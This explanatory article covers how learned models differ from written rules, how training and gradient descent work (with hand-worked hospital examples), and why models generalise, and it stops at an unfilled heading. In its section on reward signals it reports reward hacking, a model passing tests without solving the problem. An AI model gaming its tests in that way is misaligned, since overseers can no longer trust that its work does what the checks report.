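# How AI systems make decisions from patterns learned in data, and what this means for their reliability

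## Decisions written as rules and decisions learned from data

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems in use today make decisions using a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's vital signs, into an output, such as a label or a risk score. In a process called machine learning, a computer sets the function's adjustable numbers, or parameters, by fitting the function to a large collection of examples. In ordinary programming, by contrast, a person writes down what the computer should do in each case. Learned models now filter spam, flag suspicious bank payments, analyze medical scans and run chatbots, and their reliability depends largely on what the examples contained.

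### A temperature alarm and an infection alert

A ward alarm that sounds whenever a patient's temperature passes 38.5 °C follows a written rule. Somebody chose the number and can explain why. If the thermometer works, anyone who reads the rule can predict what the alarm will do at 38.4 °C and at 38.6 °C without testing it on patients. The rule may still be a poor one, since some patients with a serious infection have no fever, but a doctor can see that flaw by reading the rule and object to it.

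In this invented example, a hospital wants an earlier and better warning. Staff gather past records from the adult wards. Each record contains a patient's temperature, heart rate and breathing rate, all measured at one moment, and notes whether doctors confirmed a serious infection within the next 24 hours. A program adjusts a model's parameters step by step until the model's risk scores match the recorded outcomes about as closely as they can. Once the alert is running, a nurse enters the same three measurements for a new patient, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the alert sounds if the score passes a level the hospital has set.

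The hospital's system learned from the records how much a racing heart should count against a normal temperature, without anyone specifying it. An engineer can still inspect the program, the records and, because there are only three signs, the parameters themselves. The parameters might show that faster breathing raises the score and by how much, but not why it should count that much. The parameter for breathing rate has its value because that value fitted these patients, so anyone who wants to judge it has to ask who the patients were and how the doctors decided which of them had an infection.

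In large models, even the parameters are unreadable. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies study of learned components in systems such as cars and medical devices, reports that engineers can easily see that a large image model extracts informative features (properties of the input on which its output depends) but struggle to establish where each feature begins and ends. As a result, they cannot look inside the model to find the cases its training missed.

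The purpose behind a decision can also be hard to see. *What is AI?*, an explainer from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, gives the example of a driving system with the rule "If the traffic light is red, stop." The rule does not state its aims of obeying the law and avoiding crashes, but its designer knows them. When a system instead learns its aims by imitating data, as a language model does with human writing, the engineer may not know what those aims are.

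Some AI systems follow rules written by people rather than learned from data. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what software the EU's AI Act covers, count early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, although their makers encoded doctors' knowledge by hand. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that such systems had explicit rules that a person could inspect. Some learned models are readable too. The OECD mentions decision-tree learning, which derives a tree of logical conditions from data. Behaviour can be hard to foresee even when people write the rules. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, which were enough for it to make legal moves, but it found good moves mostly by searching through possible continuations.

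### Training and inference

Training is the stage at which a program adjusts the parameters so that the model's outputs on the example data score better. The score is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and training reduces it. Inference is the later stage, in which someone runs the trained model on a new input. (Legal texts use the word more widely. Both the OECD and the European Commission read "infers how to generate outputs" as covering the building of the model as well as its use.)

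People describe both training a model and using it as finding patterns, but they mean something different in each case. The European Commission gives the example of a spam filter. People first label a collection of emails as spam or not spam, and training derives the regularities that separate the two groups. This takes many examples because the regularities exist only across many emails. When a new message arrives, the filter computes whether it has the properties that went with spam in the collection. The filter needs only that message, because the model's parameters already encode the pattern.

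Distinguishing faulty measurements from a pattern that does not apply helps in tracing an error. If a nurse miscounts a patient's breaths, an infection alert may give a bad score even though the pattern it learned is sound. If every measurement is right but the alert learned from records of patients unlike this one, it may detect its pattern correctly and still mislead, because the pattern does not hold for this patient.

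That second error concerns the distribution, which is how often each kind of input, together with its correct answer, occurs in a given setting. A heart rate of 130 is unusual and worrying on the adult wards but ordinary among infants. A model fitted to adult records reflects the adult distribution, and unless someone adds the patient's age to its inputs, its calculation doesn't account for the change of ward.

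People do not have to label the examples. A language model trains on text, and the correct answer at each point is the next piece of the text. In reinforcement learning, a program produces its own examples by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for good results; the European Commission cites a robot arm that learns to grasp objects. Many systems keep their parameters fixed during use, but others continue to change, and the OECD warns that such changes can invalidate assurances about performance and safety that held when the system went into service.

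A model does nothing until other software gives it inputs and acts on its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes the model GPT-5 from ChatGPT, the system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. An agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools, such as a web browser or a computer's file system. The infection alert produces one score, while an agent that books travel may take dozens of steps, each of which changes the situation for the next.

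### Why anyone learns a rule instead of writing one

Doctors could write a passable infection rule by hand, but nobody has managed to write one for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which deals with how learned software might gain safety certification, starts from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". That definition works for people because they already know what a person looks like. A computer receives a grid of brightness and colour values, and no verbal definition of "person" covers the grids produced by someone on crutches, someone in a long coat at dusk and someone half hidden by a parked van. The white paper describes this as a gap between the concept in the specification and the data the system receives, and observes that machine learning excels in the areas where this gap is wide.

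Before deep learning (machine learning with many-layered networks of simple computing units), engineers designed the features for object recognition by hand, deciding which properties of an image the computer should measure. Deep learning systems learn these features from data. According to the National Academies, this change reduced the error rate on ImageNet, a standard test in which a program must name the object in a photograph, from 26 per cent to under 3 per cent. Driving also involves what the European Commission calls "a practically infinite number of possible situations", and the Commission says that systems working from predefined rules cannot cope with that much complexity.

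Learned controllers have also beaten expert humans, within limits. The National Academies describe a racing drone whose controller, trained by reinforcement learning, beat the Swiss drone racing champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the track slightly, the human champions won easily. The controller had learned to fly the original course very fast, but little of what it learned carried over to a different one.

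### Examples in place of a specification

In conventional engineering, a specification states what a component must do, and testers check the component against it. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assumes that this specification exists and is complete. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) points out that a learned component violates this assumption, because a set of training examples replaces the specification and is "necessarily incomplete".

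A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), explains why replacing a specification with a training set matters. A specification covers a whole class of cases, possibly an infinite one. For example, "stop for any pedestrian in the lane" applies to pedestrians whom no engineer has ever seen. A training set contains only particular examples, and nobody can guarantee that they represent the rest of the class. Training also doesn't test the model, because it fits the model to those examples. Good agreement with them is therefore almost automatic and is little evidence of how the model will handle other cases.

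*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* is more accommodating. It allows data to complement a list of explicit requirements and accepts that data may sometimes be the only available way to specify the function. The National Academies go further, saying that the correct functioning of any learned component "is specified by its data". They add that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every camera image in combination with every reading from a vehicle's laser scanner. These works disagree partly over whether a data set should be called a specification, but they all agree that it is incomplete, which is what matters in practice.

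The 38.5-degree alarm ignores breathing and heart rate, but it specifies an answer for every possible temperature, and a reader can easily see what the rule omits. If the hospital has never had a patient with a low temperature, very fast breathing and a slow heart, its records don't show how risky that combination is. The model still returns a score for such a patient, in the same format as any other. The score's accuracy depends on the assumption that patients with similar signs have similar risks, which the records can't confirm for combinations of signs they don't contain.

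Training examples can also cause errors on the cases they do include. Someone has to draw a box around each object in a training image and name it, and the National Academies note that missing boxes and wrong names harm the result. They also report that learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes on uncommon ones, which is a problem when the uncommon cases are the dangerous ones. Engineers can reduce these errors by writing requirements for the data, as *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommends, and checking the collected examples against them. For example, they might require images of pedestrians at night or in wheelchairs. This helps only with gaps that somebody thought of, and existing engineering standards have had to adjust to that limit.

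### Accuracy, reliability and safety

Accuracy and reliability have separate meanings here, though people often use them as near-synonyms. Accuracy is the share of cases in a given test on which the output is correct. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), published by NIST, the US government's standards institute, uses an international standard's definition of reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Pan and colleagues also require evidence that a system is reliable, and argue that average accuracy on a benchmark measures a system's capability but does not establish its reliability.

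The National Academies define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and regard a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that context. No system is absolutely safe, and the tolerable level differs between, for example, passenger and military flights.

The infection alert can be accurate and still be unsafe or unreliable. Suppose that over a year it scores 1,000 patients, of whom 10 develop a serious infection, and that it is wrong about 10 patients in total. Its accuracy is 99 per cent, whichever patients it gets wrong. If the 10 errors are false alarms, nurses make 10 unnecessary visits. If they are the 10 infected patients, the alert has missed everyone it was meant to find, and some of them may die. The accuracy for the year would also be 99 per cent if all 10 errors fell on the one night after the ward changed its thermometers, although a hospital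 that needs the alert every night would probably not consider it reliable. The old temperature alarm can perform its stated function for years without failing while a patient with an infection and no fever goes untreated.

Good accuracy can still leave far too much risk in a system that can kill. The National Academies note that a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet counts as excellent, whereas current practice for critical software aims at failure rates below one in a billion. The comparison is rough, because a misclassified photograph is not in itself an accident and safety standards often count dangerous failures per hour of operation, not per decision. Still, the committee considers the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone, and concludes that the rest of the system must be designed to tolerate frequent perception errors.

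Safety assurance is the work of producing justified, evidence-based confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. It usually results in a safety case, a structured argument that sets out the evidence for a stated use. (CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also uses "assurance" to mean making an AI system easy for its human operators to analyse and understand.) For aircraft, engineers can use mathematical methods such as control theory to show that the chance of failure is extremely low. CSET notes that modern machine learning offers no comparable guarantee. Confidence in a learned component therefore has to come mainly from evidence about how it behaves. Pan and colleagues hold that when the model or the software around it changes, the affected parts need testing again, because earlier results may no longer apply.

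## How training turns examples into a model

Training repeats a short cycle. The model computes an output for an example, and the loss measures the error in that output. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly different, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The cycle is the same for a model with three parameters, which is small enough to train by hand, as for one with hundreds of billions.

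### Scoring a prediction and correcting it

Logistic regression is one of the simplest learned models that produce a probability. It multiplies each input x by a parameter called a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more parameter, the bias b. (The name has nothing to do with prejudice.) The sum z can be any number, so a second formula turns it into a probability p between 0 and 1:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

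p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The probability approaches 1 as the sum rises and 0 as it falls, so an input with a positive weight counts as evidence for "yes" and one with a negative weight counts as evidence for "no".

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the formula to judge whether a film review is favourable. Its model has six inputs, including the number of positive words, weighted 2.5, and the number of negative words, weighted −5. For a review that calls the writing second-rate but the cast great, z is 0.833 and p is 0.70.

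To score that output, let y be 1 if the correct answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". The usual loss for this kind of model is cross-entropy:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Because y is either 0 or 1, one of the two terms is always zero, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the film review is favourable, the loss is −ln 0.70, or 0.36, and if it is unfavourable, the loss is −ln 0.30, or 1.2. Confident mistakes produce a much larger loss, such as 4.6 when the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01.

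The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. Gradient descent moves every parameter against its slope. Jurafsky and Martin compare this to a hiker in a canyon who wants to reach the river and always walks in the steepest downhill direction. For logistic regression with cross-entropy, the slope and the update are simple:

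slope for wⱼ = (p − y) xⱼ

new wⱼ = old wⱼ − η (p − y) xⱼ

Engineers choose the learning rate, or step size, η (eta). The bias follows the same rule, with its input fixed at 1. A weight changes more when the model's error, p − y, is larger, and it does not change on examples where its input is 0.

The textbook also works through a single update, starting from zero weights, with a step size of 0.1 and one favourable review that contains three positive words and two negative ones. The model gives the review a 0.5 probability of being favourable, so the error is −0.5. The update raises the weight for positive words to 0.15 and the weight for negative words to 0.10. The model now treats negative words as evidence of a good review because two of them occurred in one, and only further reviews can correct this.

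### Four patients worked by hand

A simplified version of the hospital's infection alert has two yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient has a fever, and whether a blood test shows raised lactate, a substance that can build up when tissues run short of oxygen. The hospital has records for four patients. All the parameters start at zero, the step size is 1, and each step uses the average slope over all four.

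| Fever | Raised lactate | Outcome (y) | Score at the start | Error (p − y) | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ill (1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.562 |
| 1 | 0 | well (0) | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | ill (1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.562 |
| 0 | 0 | well (0) | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

At the start every patient scores 0.5, and the mean loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The slope for lactate is (−0.5 + 0 − 0.5 + 0) / 4 = −0.25, so a step in the opposite direction raises the lactate weight from 0 to 0.25. The slope for fever is (−0.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0, because one patient with a fever was ill and the other was well, so the fever weight stays at 0. The bias also stays at 0, because half the patients were ill. This step lowers the mean loss to 0.635.

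A second step raises the lactate weight to 0.469, lowers the bias to −0.031 and reduces the mean loss to 0.587. It also gives fever a weight of −0.016, so the alert now treats a fever as very slight evidence of health. The records don't support this, since fever is equally common among the ill and the well. The negative weight arose because the first step reduced the error on the ill patient with a fever from 0.5 to 0.438 but left the error on the well patient with a fever at 0.5, so the two errors no longer cancelled out. With enough further steps, the fever weight becomes negligible beside the lactate weight, but a doctor who read the parameters at this point as medical knowledge would learn something false.

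These steps could continue forever. Raised lactate separates these four patients perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the scores approach certainty, even though they are based on only four people. With a lactate weight of 10, a fever weight of 0 and a bias of −5, the ill patients score 0.993, the well patients score 0.007, and the mean loss is about 0.007. Doubling the lactate weight and the bias would lower the loss further. Engineers may stop training when the loss on a separate set of examples starts to rise, or add a penalty for large weights.

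Training has made raised lactate a predictor of illness by increasing one of the model's parameters. The model contains no explanation of why lactate predicts illness. The calculation used only columns of ones and zeros, so any other input with the same values, such as which of two machines took the reading, would have received the same weight.

### Bigger data sets

Averaging over every example before each step would take too long with a large data set. Stochastic gradient descent instead estimates the slopes from one randomly chosen example or a batch of them. The estimate is less exact, but the program can make many more updates in the same time.

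*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a large language model with a more elaborate variant of this method. Training covered 45 trillion tokens (small pieces of text or images) in batches of about 100 million, which works out to roughly 447,000 updates. The engineers raised the main step size to 0.00026 over the first 2,000 updates, kept it there until the model had processed 28 trillion tokens, and then gradually lowered it to a tenth of that. Step size matters because, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, steps that are too large overshoot the minimum of the loss, and steps that are too small take too long to reach it.

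### Layers and backpropagation

Logistic regression cannot express every pattern. Both a high temperature and an unusually low one can accompany a serious infection, but a model with a single weight for temperature can only make the predicted risk always rise or always fall as temperature increases. An engineer could solve this by adding another input by hand, such as the distance from 37 °C. A neural network learns such features from the examples.

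The building block of a neural network is a unit. In the lecture slides *Simple Neural Networks and Neural Language Models*, a unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and passes the result through a non-linear function, meaning one whose graph is not a straight line. A common choice replaces every negative number with 0. Two such units could turn a temperature T into two features, and an output unit could combine them:

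h₁ = max(0, T − 38)

h₂ = max(0, 36 − T)

z = 2h₁ + 2h₂ − 1

At 37 °C both features are 0 and the risk is 0.27. At 39.5 °C the feature h₁ is 1.5 and the risk is 0.88, and at 34.5 °C the feature h₂ raises the risk to the same value. Another layer could combine these features with others computed from breathing and heart rate, since each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Without the non-linear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum.

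In a real network, the 38, the 36 and the 2s are parameters that training has to set. The records contain no correct values for h₁ or h₂, so backpropagation works backwards from the loss. Suppose a patient with a temperature of 34.5 °C was ill. The model's risk is 0.88, so the error at the output is 0.88 − 1 = −0.12. The sum z rises by 2 for every 1 that h₂ rises, and h₂ rises by 1 for every degree that its threshold of 36 rises. Multiplying the error by these two rates gives the slope of the loss with respect to the threshold, −0.12 × 2 × 1 = −0.24. With a step size of 0.1, the threshold moves from 36 to 36.024, which raises this patient's risk slightly. The other threshold stays at 38 because h₁ is 0 for this patient and a small change in the threshold would not alter it.

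The chain of multiplications is longer in a network with many layers. The program works backward from the output, reusing each layer's results to calculate those for the layer before, so it finds the slopes for every parameter in a single pass. This method is called backpropagation. Minneker (2026), in *Neural Networks*, dates the first learnable network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, to 1958 and backpropagation to 1986, although several researchers had developed versions of the method earlier.

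The loss for logistic regression is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Jurafsky and Martin note that networks with several layers lack this guarantee, and that training may never reach the lowest possible loss. Training these networks also starts from small random parameter values, because if all the units in a layer began with identical parameters, they would receive identical corrections and remain copies of one another. Two training runs on the same examples can therefore end with different parameters.

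### Where the correct answer comes from

The work of labelling examples by hand, as doctors do for the infection alert, limits how many examples a project can use. A language model doesn't need these labels because the text already contains the correct next token at each position. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call this self-supervision in another chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. After "So long and thanks for", their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. If the text continues with "all", the loss is 0.82; if it continues with "the", the loss is 1.11. The program then adds the true token to the context, whatever the model predicted, and moves on to the next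 position. Backpropagation uses the average loss over the batch to adjust all the parameters.

To predict text well, a model must learn many kinds of patterns. It can learn that dahlias are flowers, or that the square root of 4 is 2, because these facts help it predict the next token. Jurafsky and Martin add that repeated sentences like "The professor said that he" could lead it to associate professors only with men. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true or fair, so a false claim that many websites repeat becomes more probable in the same way as a true one.

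Engineers influence these patterns mainly by choosing the text. They filter it to favour sources such as Wikipedia and try to remove abusive material. According to Jurafsky and Martin, models trained without toxic text produce somewhat less toxic language but are also worse at detecting it. After this first stage, called pretraining, engineers usually continue with instruction tuning, which applies the same loss to a smaller collection of instructions paired with suitable responses.

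Reinforcement learning is useful when people cannot supply the correct output but can score an attempt. The National Academies cite AlphaGo, which used it to beat the world champion at the board game Go. A program usually cannot calculate the slope of a reward directly, because the reward comes from a game or a test outside the model. Instead, it makes attempts that scored well more probable. In a basic version, the update is:

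change in parameters = η × (reward − average reward) × gradient of ln p(attempt)

Here p(attempt) is the probability the model assigned to its attempt. Training on a labelled example also raises the log-probability of an answer, but a person supplies that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates the answer, and the reward determines whether the update makes it more or less probable and by how much. An excellent answer that the model never tries receives no reward, so the update cannot reinforce it.

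### Rewards in reasoning models

Many chatbots learned partly from human preferences. People compared two responses to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learned to predict which one they would prefer. Developers then trained the language model to write responses that the reward model would score highly. Developers of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also use rewards based on results that a program can check. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as training on tasks with checkable outcomes, such as math problems, without needing human feedback.

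DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek described in January 2025, went straight from pretraining to this kind of reinforcement learning. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), it received one reward for a correct answer and another for placing its reasoning between the required markers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that rewarding outcomes led the model to produce long chains of reasoning, which nobody had written out for it to copy.

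The method behind this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose two answers out of eight are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the update makes the two correct answers more probable and the other six less probable. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and no answer gains an advantage. Training therefore needs questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

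Neither of R1-Zero's rewards depended on whether a person could follow the reasoning, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* reports that the model's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers changed both the training data and the rewards, in stages described in the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). They first trained the model on some examples, then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy, format and consistent language. Next, they selected the best of the model's own answers, combined them with other material into about 800,000 examples, and trained on those. A final round of reinforcement learning added rewards from a model of human preferences for helpfulness and safety.

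*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a later family of models, describes using simple rules or test cases to score tasks that are easy to check. For tasks that are harder to check, the language model being trained also judges each answer against a written rubric. The developers first train separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding. More than ten of these then serve as teachers for the final model. It writes its own answers, and the loss measures how far its probabilities for each token differ from those of the relevant teacher. This gives the final model a more detailed signal than a single correct token or a single reward, but it also passes on whatever the specialists learned from their own rewards.

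### Only the score counts

Whether the signal comes from labels, text or rewards, training favours whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward. The engineers' intentions affect the result only through the examples, the score or the design of the model and its training method. The design helps determine which pattern the model learns when several fit equally well.

Engineers can shape a model's behaviour by changing how they train it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes three levels of reasoning effort, produced by training with different penalties for length and different limits on how much the model could write. The resulting models reason at different lengths. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all the improvement from its later training stages to better data and tasks, since the optimisation procedure was standard. This is the company's own assessment, but it fits the arithmetic of training,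 in which the same update rule produces different models from different examples.

It also means that the model can learn to exploit flaws in the score. In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. DeepSeek's developers avoided a neural reward model for R1-Zero because they found that it "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training, according to a passage quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). Rule-based rewards are harder to exploit, but they cover only what someone has managed to write as a rule. *DeepSeek-V4* calls its newer rubric-based scoring "highly robust", but a judge that shares parameters with the model it scores could plausibly share that model's mistakes.

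*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes several checks on coding tasks before they are used in training. One AI agent removes traces that could reveal the solution, several others attempt the task, and another reviews their attempts for factual errors and "hackability risks". If the task fails the review, a repair agent corrects it and adjusts parts that are too easy or too difficult. The developers also re-examine tasks when later training runs produce new attempts. These checks can remove loopholes that the reviewing agent recognises, but any it misses remain in the reward, and training can reinforce exploiting them as readily as solving the task correctly.

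## Why a fitted pattern can hold for new cases

The hospital needs good scores for future patients, since it already knows what happened to the patients in its records. Good performance on inputs outside the training data is called generalisation, and gradient descent alone does not guarantee it. A program that stored every past record and looked up the answer would make no errors on the training data but would be useless for a new patient.

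### New cases from the same source

The standard justification for learning from examples assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases, and that all the cases are independent of each other. A pollster relies on the same idea when using a random sample of 1,000 voters to estimate the views of millions. For the infection alert, the first assumption is that next year's patients will show the same mix of signs and outcomes as last year's. Independence matters because repeated readings from one patient add less information than readings from new patients, so 20 readings from each of 500 patients would provide much less evidence than one reading from each of 10,000 patients.

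*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026), a philosophical study of learning theory, calls this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. Last year's records cannot prove that next year will be similar. If the hospital replaces its thermometers or starts admitting different patients, the assumption may fail, along with any guarantee that depends on it.

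### From a sample to a guarantee

Under this assumption, an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how misleading a sample can be. For one model, fixed in advance and tried on n examples:

chance that (true error − observed error) > ε is at most e^(−2nε²)

The true error is the share of all future cases that the model would get wrong, and ε (epsilon) is a margin added to its error rate on the examples. For 95% confidence, the chance that the true error exceeds this total must be at most 0.05. With 10,000 examples, ε = √(ln 20 / 20,000), or about 1.2 percentage points. If a model is wrong on 5% of the examples, its true error is therefore at most about 6.2%, with 95% confidence.

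Training breaks the condition that the model is fixed in advance, because it selects a model for doing well on these very examples. Suppose a million models guess at random on 20 yes-or-no questions. About one of them will get all 20 right by luck, and a procedure that picks the highest scorer will pick that one. To allow for this, the bound for N candidate models multiplies the chance of a misleading result by N. Solving for the margin, with δ (delta) as the accepted chance of being wrong, gives:

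ε = √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For the best of a million models, the margin is only about 2.9 points, because it depends on the logarithm of N, the number of candidates. But a network with a billion 32-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 32 billion possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 22 billion, which makes the margin more than 100,000 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, the bound gives no information. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 1.1 trillion examples.

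Statistical learning theory refines this by replacing the number of models with their capacity, a measure of how flexibly they can fit arbitrary labels. For instance, straight dividing lines have a lower capacity than curved ones. This supported the traditional advice to keep models simple, but it did not help with large networks, whose capacity is also enormous.

Engineers can avoid the problem by holding back some examples as a test set. The model is trained without those examples, so the 1.2-point margin applies however many parameters it has. A test set can show that a large network generalises to cases from the same distribution, but not why.

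### Networks that memorise random labels

One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the models a network could represent. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this by replacing the correct labels on training images with random ones. Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so a method that could reach only simple models should have failed to fit them. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and trucks, where guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy.

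| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

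The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only slightly longer. One network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on about a million ImageNet images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

With identical training, Inception's accuracy was about 14 points lower on test images than on training images when the labels were true, and about 90 points lower when they were random. Any guaranteed limit on this gap that depends only on the network and the training method must hold in both cases, so it cannot be much below 90 points. Explanations that depend only on those two things therefore cannot account for the much smaller gap with true labels. In the results in the table, the network generalised fairly well from true labels without explicit regularisation, meaning measures such as penalties for large weights. Adding such a penalty and randomly cropping the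 training images raised its test accuracy on true labels to 89.05 per cent.

### Double descent

Textbooks taught that error on new cases follows a U-shaped curve as models become more flexible. A model that is too rigid misses real patterns, and one that is too flexible fits chance features of its training data. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended this curve to much larger models. They described a "double descent", in which error fell, rose to a peak near the point where a model was just large enough to fit every training example, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

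Error on new cases peaks when the model has barely enough parameters to match every example, because there are then few ways to match them all, and the fit is distorted by every error in the data. A larger model can match the examples in many ways, and training can settle on a smoother one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces this pattern back to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a simple linear model, so it is not unique to deep networks. However, Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 critique which found that, for several methods other than deep learning, the second fall in error disappears under a better measure of model size.

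### Choosing among perfect fits

All three networks in the table fitted the true training labels perfectly, yet their test accuracy ranged from 52 to 86 per cent. They learned from the same images, so the difference must come from each network's tendency to learn certain kinds of pattern, called its inductive bias. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than agreement with the training examples. According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), he also proved that a learning method without any such bias cannot do better than memorisation.

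Designers build in some of this bias deliberately. Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image, so they can recognise a cat's ear in one corner after learning it in another. Other preferences are a by-product of training, an effect called implicit regularisation. Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital from two machines' readings of the same blood sample:

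days = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In the invented records, the two machines always give the same reading, and the stay is always twice that reading. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, including 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 100 and −98. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally at every step because their inputs are equal, so it arrives at 1 and 1. Of all the perfect fits, this one has the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues show that stochastic gradient descent is biased toward small weights in the same way in linear models generally.

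The choice of weights affects the prediction only when the machines disagree. If the first machine reads 1 unit too high, the weights 1 and 1 make the prediction one day too long, while 100 and −98 make it 100 days too long. If the second machine breaks and reads zero, the weights 2 and 0 still give the right answer, while 1 and 1 give half of it. The smaller weights, 1 and 1, are therefore better for the first fault but worse for the second, and the records contain no examples of either fault.

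Researchers disagree about how much of a deep network's bias comes from gradient descent. Wilson points to experiments that drew parameters at random until a setting fit the training data. Networks found this way generalised competitively with normally trained ones. He concludes that, among the settings that fit, those that generalise well vastly outnumber those that don't, so a training method can find one without favouring them. The experiments suggest that gradient descent's own bias helps networks generalise but isn't essential.

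### Bounds based on compression

Wilson argues that decades-old theory already explains both double descent and the random-label results. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, a preference for some candidate models over others that rules none of them out. In one demonstration he fitted data with a simple second-degree polynomial, a flexible fifteenth-degree one, and the flexible one with a penalty that grew with the degree of each term. The third matched or outperformed the others on both simple and complex problems, at every data set size, because it used the higher-degree terms only when they were needed to fit the data.

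The same idea gives a better bound. Before seeing the data, someone assigns each candidate model a weight P, with all the weights adding up to no more than 1. The bound then uses ln(1/P) in place of ln N:

ε = √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If a million models share the weight equally, the margin is 2.9 points, as before. But the weights can favour models with short descriptions, and then a model's margin depends on the size of its compressed file rather than the number of possible models. With 10,000 examples, a model that compresses to 1,000 bits has a margin of about 19 points. For compressed files larger than roughly 3.6 kilobytes, the bound again becomes useless at that number of examples, but more examples raise this limit.

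Real networks can be compressible enough for this to work. Wilson cites a bound for a network with millions of parameters, which shows with at least 95 per cent probability that its error on CIFAR-10 is at most 16.6 per cent. Researchers have also obtained informative bounds for language models with billions of parameters. The method distinguishes learning from memorisation because a network that has memorised random labels has to store them, and so compresses poorly. Larger networks can even compress to a smaller size after training than smaller ones, though Wilson regards the reason as an open question.

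Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that this fully explains generalisation. The classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a whole set of models, whereas the newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects. The researchers know of no theorem that connects an individual model's simplicity to generalisation without further assumptions. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the model, since a model with a short description in one language may need a long one in another. The number of parameters is not a reliable guide either, since the curves y = sin(αx) have only one parameter, α (alpha), but infinite capacity.

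They accept that compression bounds can be informative, but only when the models that fit the data turn out to be short in a code chosen beforehand, which depends on the data. Despite this objection, Wilson's bounds still hold as guarantees for particular trained models, but they do not explain why photographs or text should have compact descriptions. Wilson also relies on real data having this kind of structure.

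Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the possibility that people create some of the structure in data when they collect, sort and standardise it. If so, changing how a hospital keeps records could weaken a learned pattern even if its patients stayed the same.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

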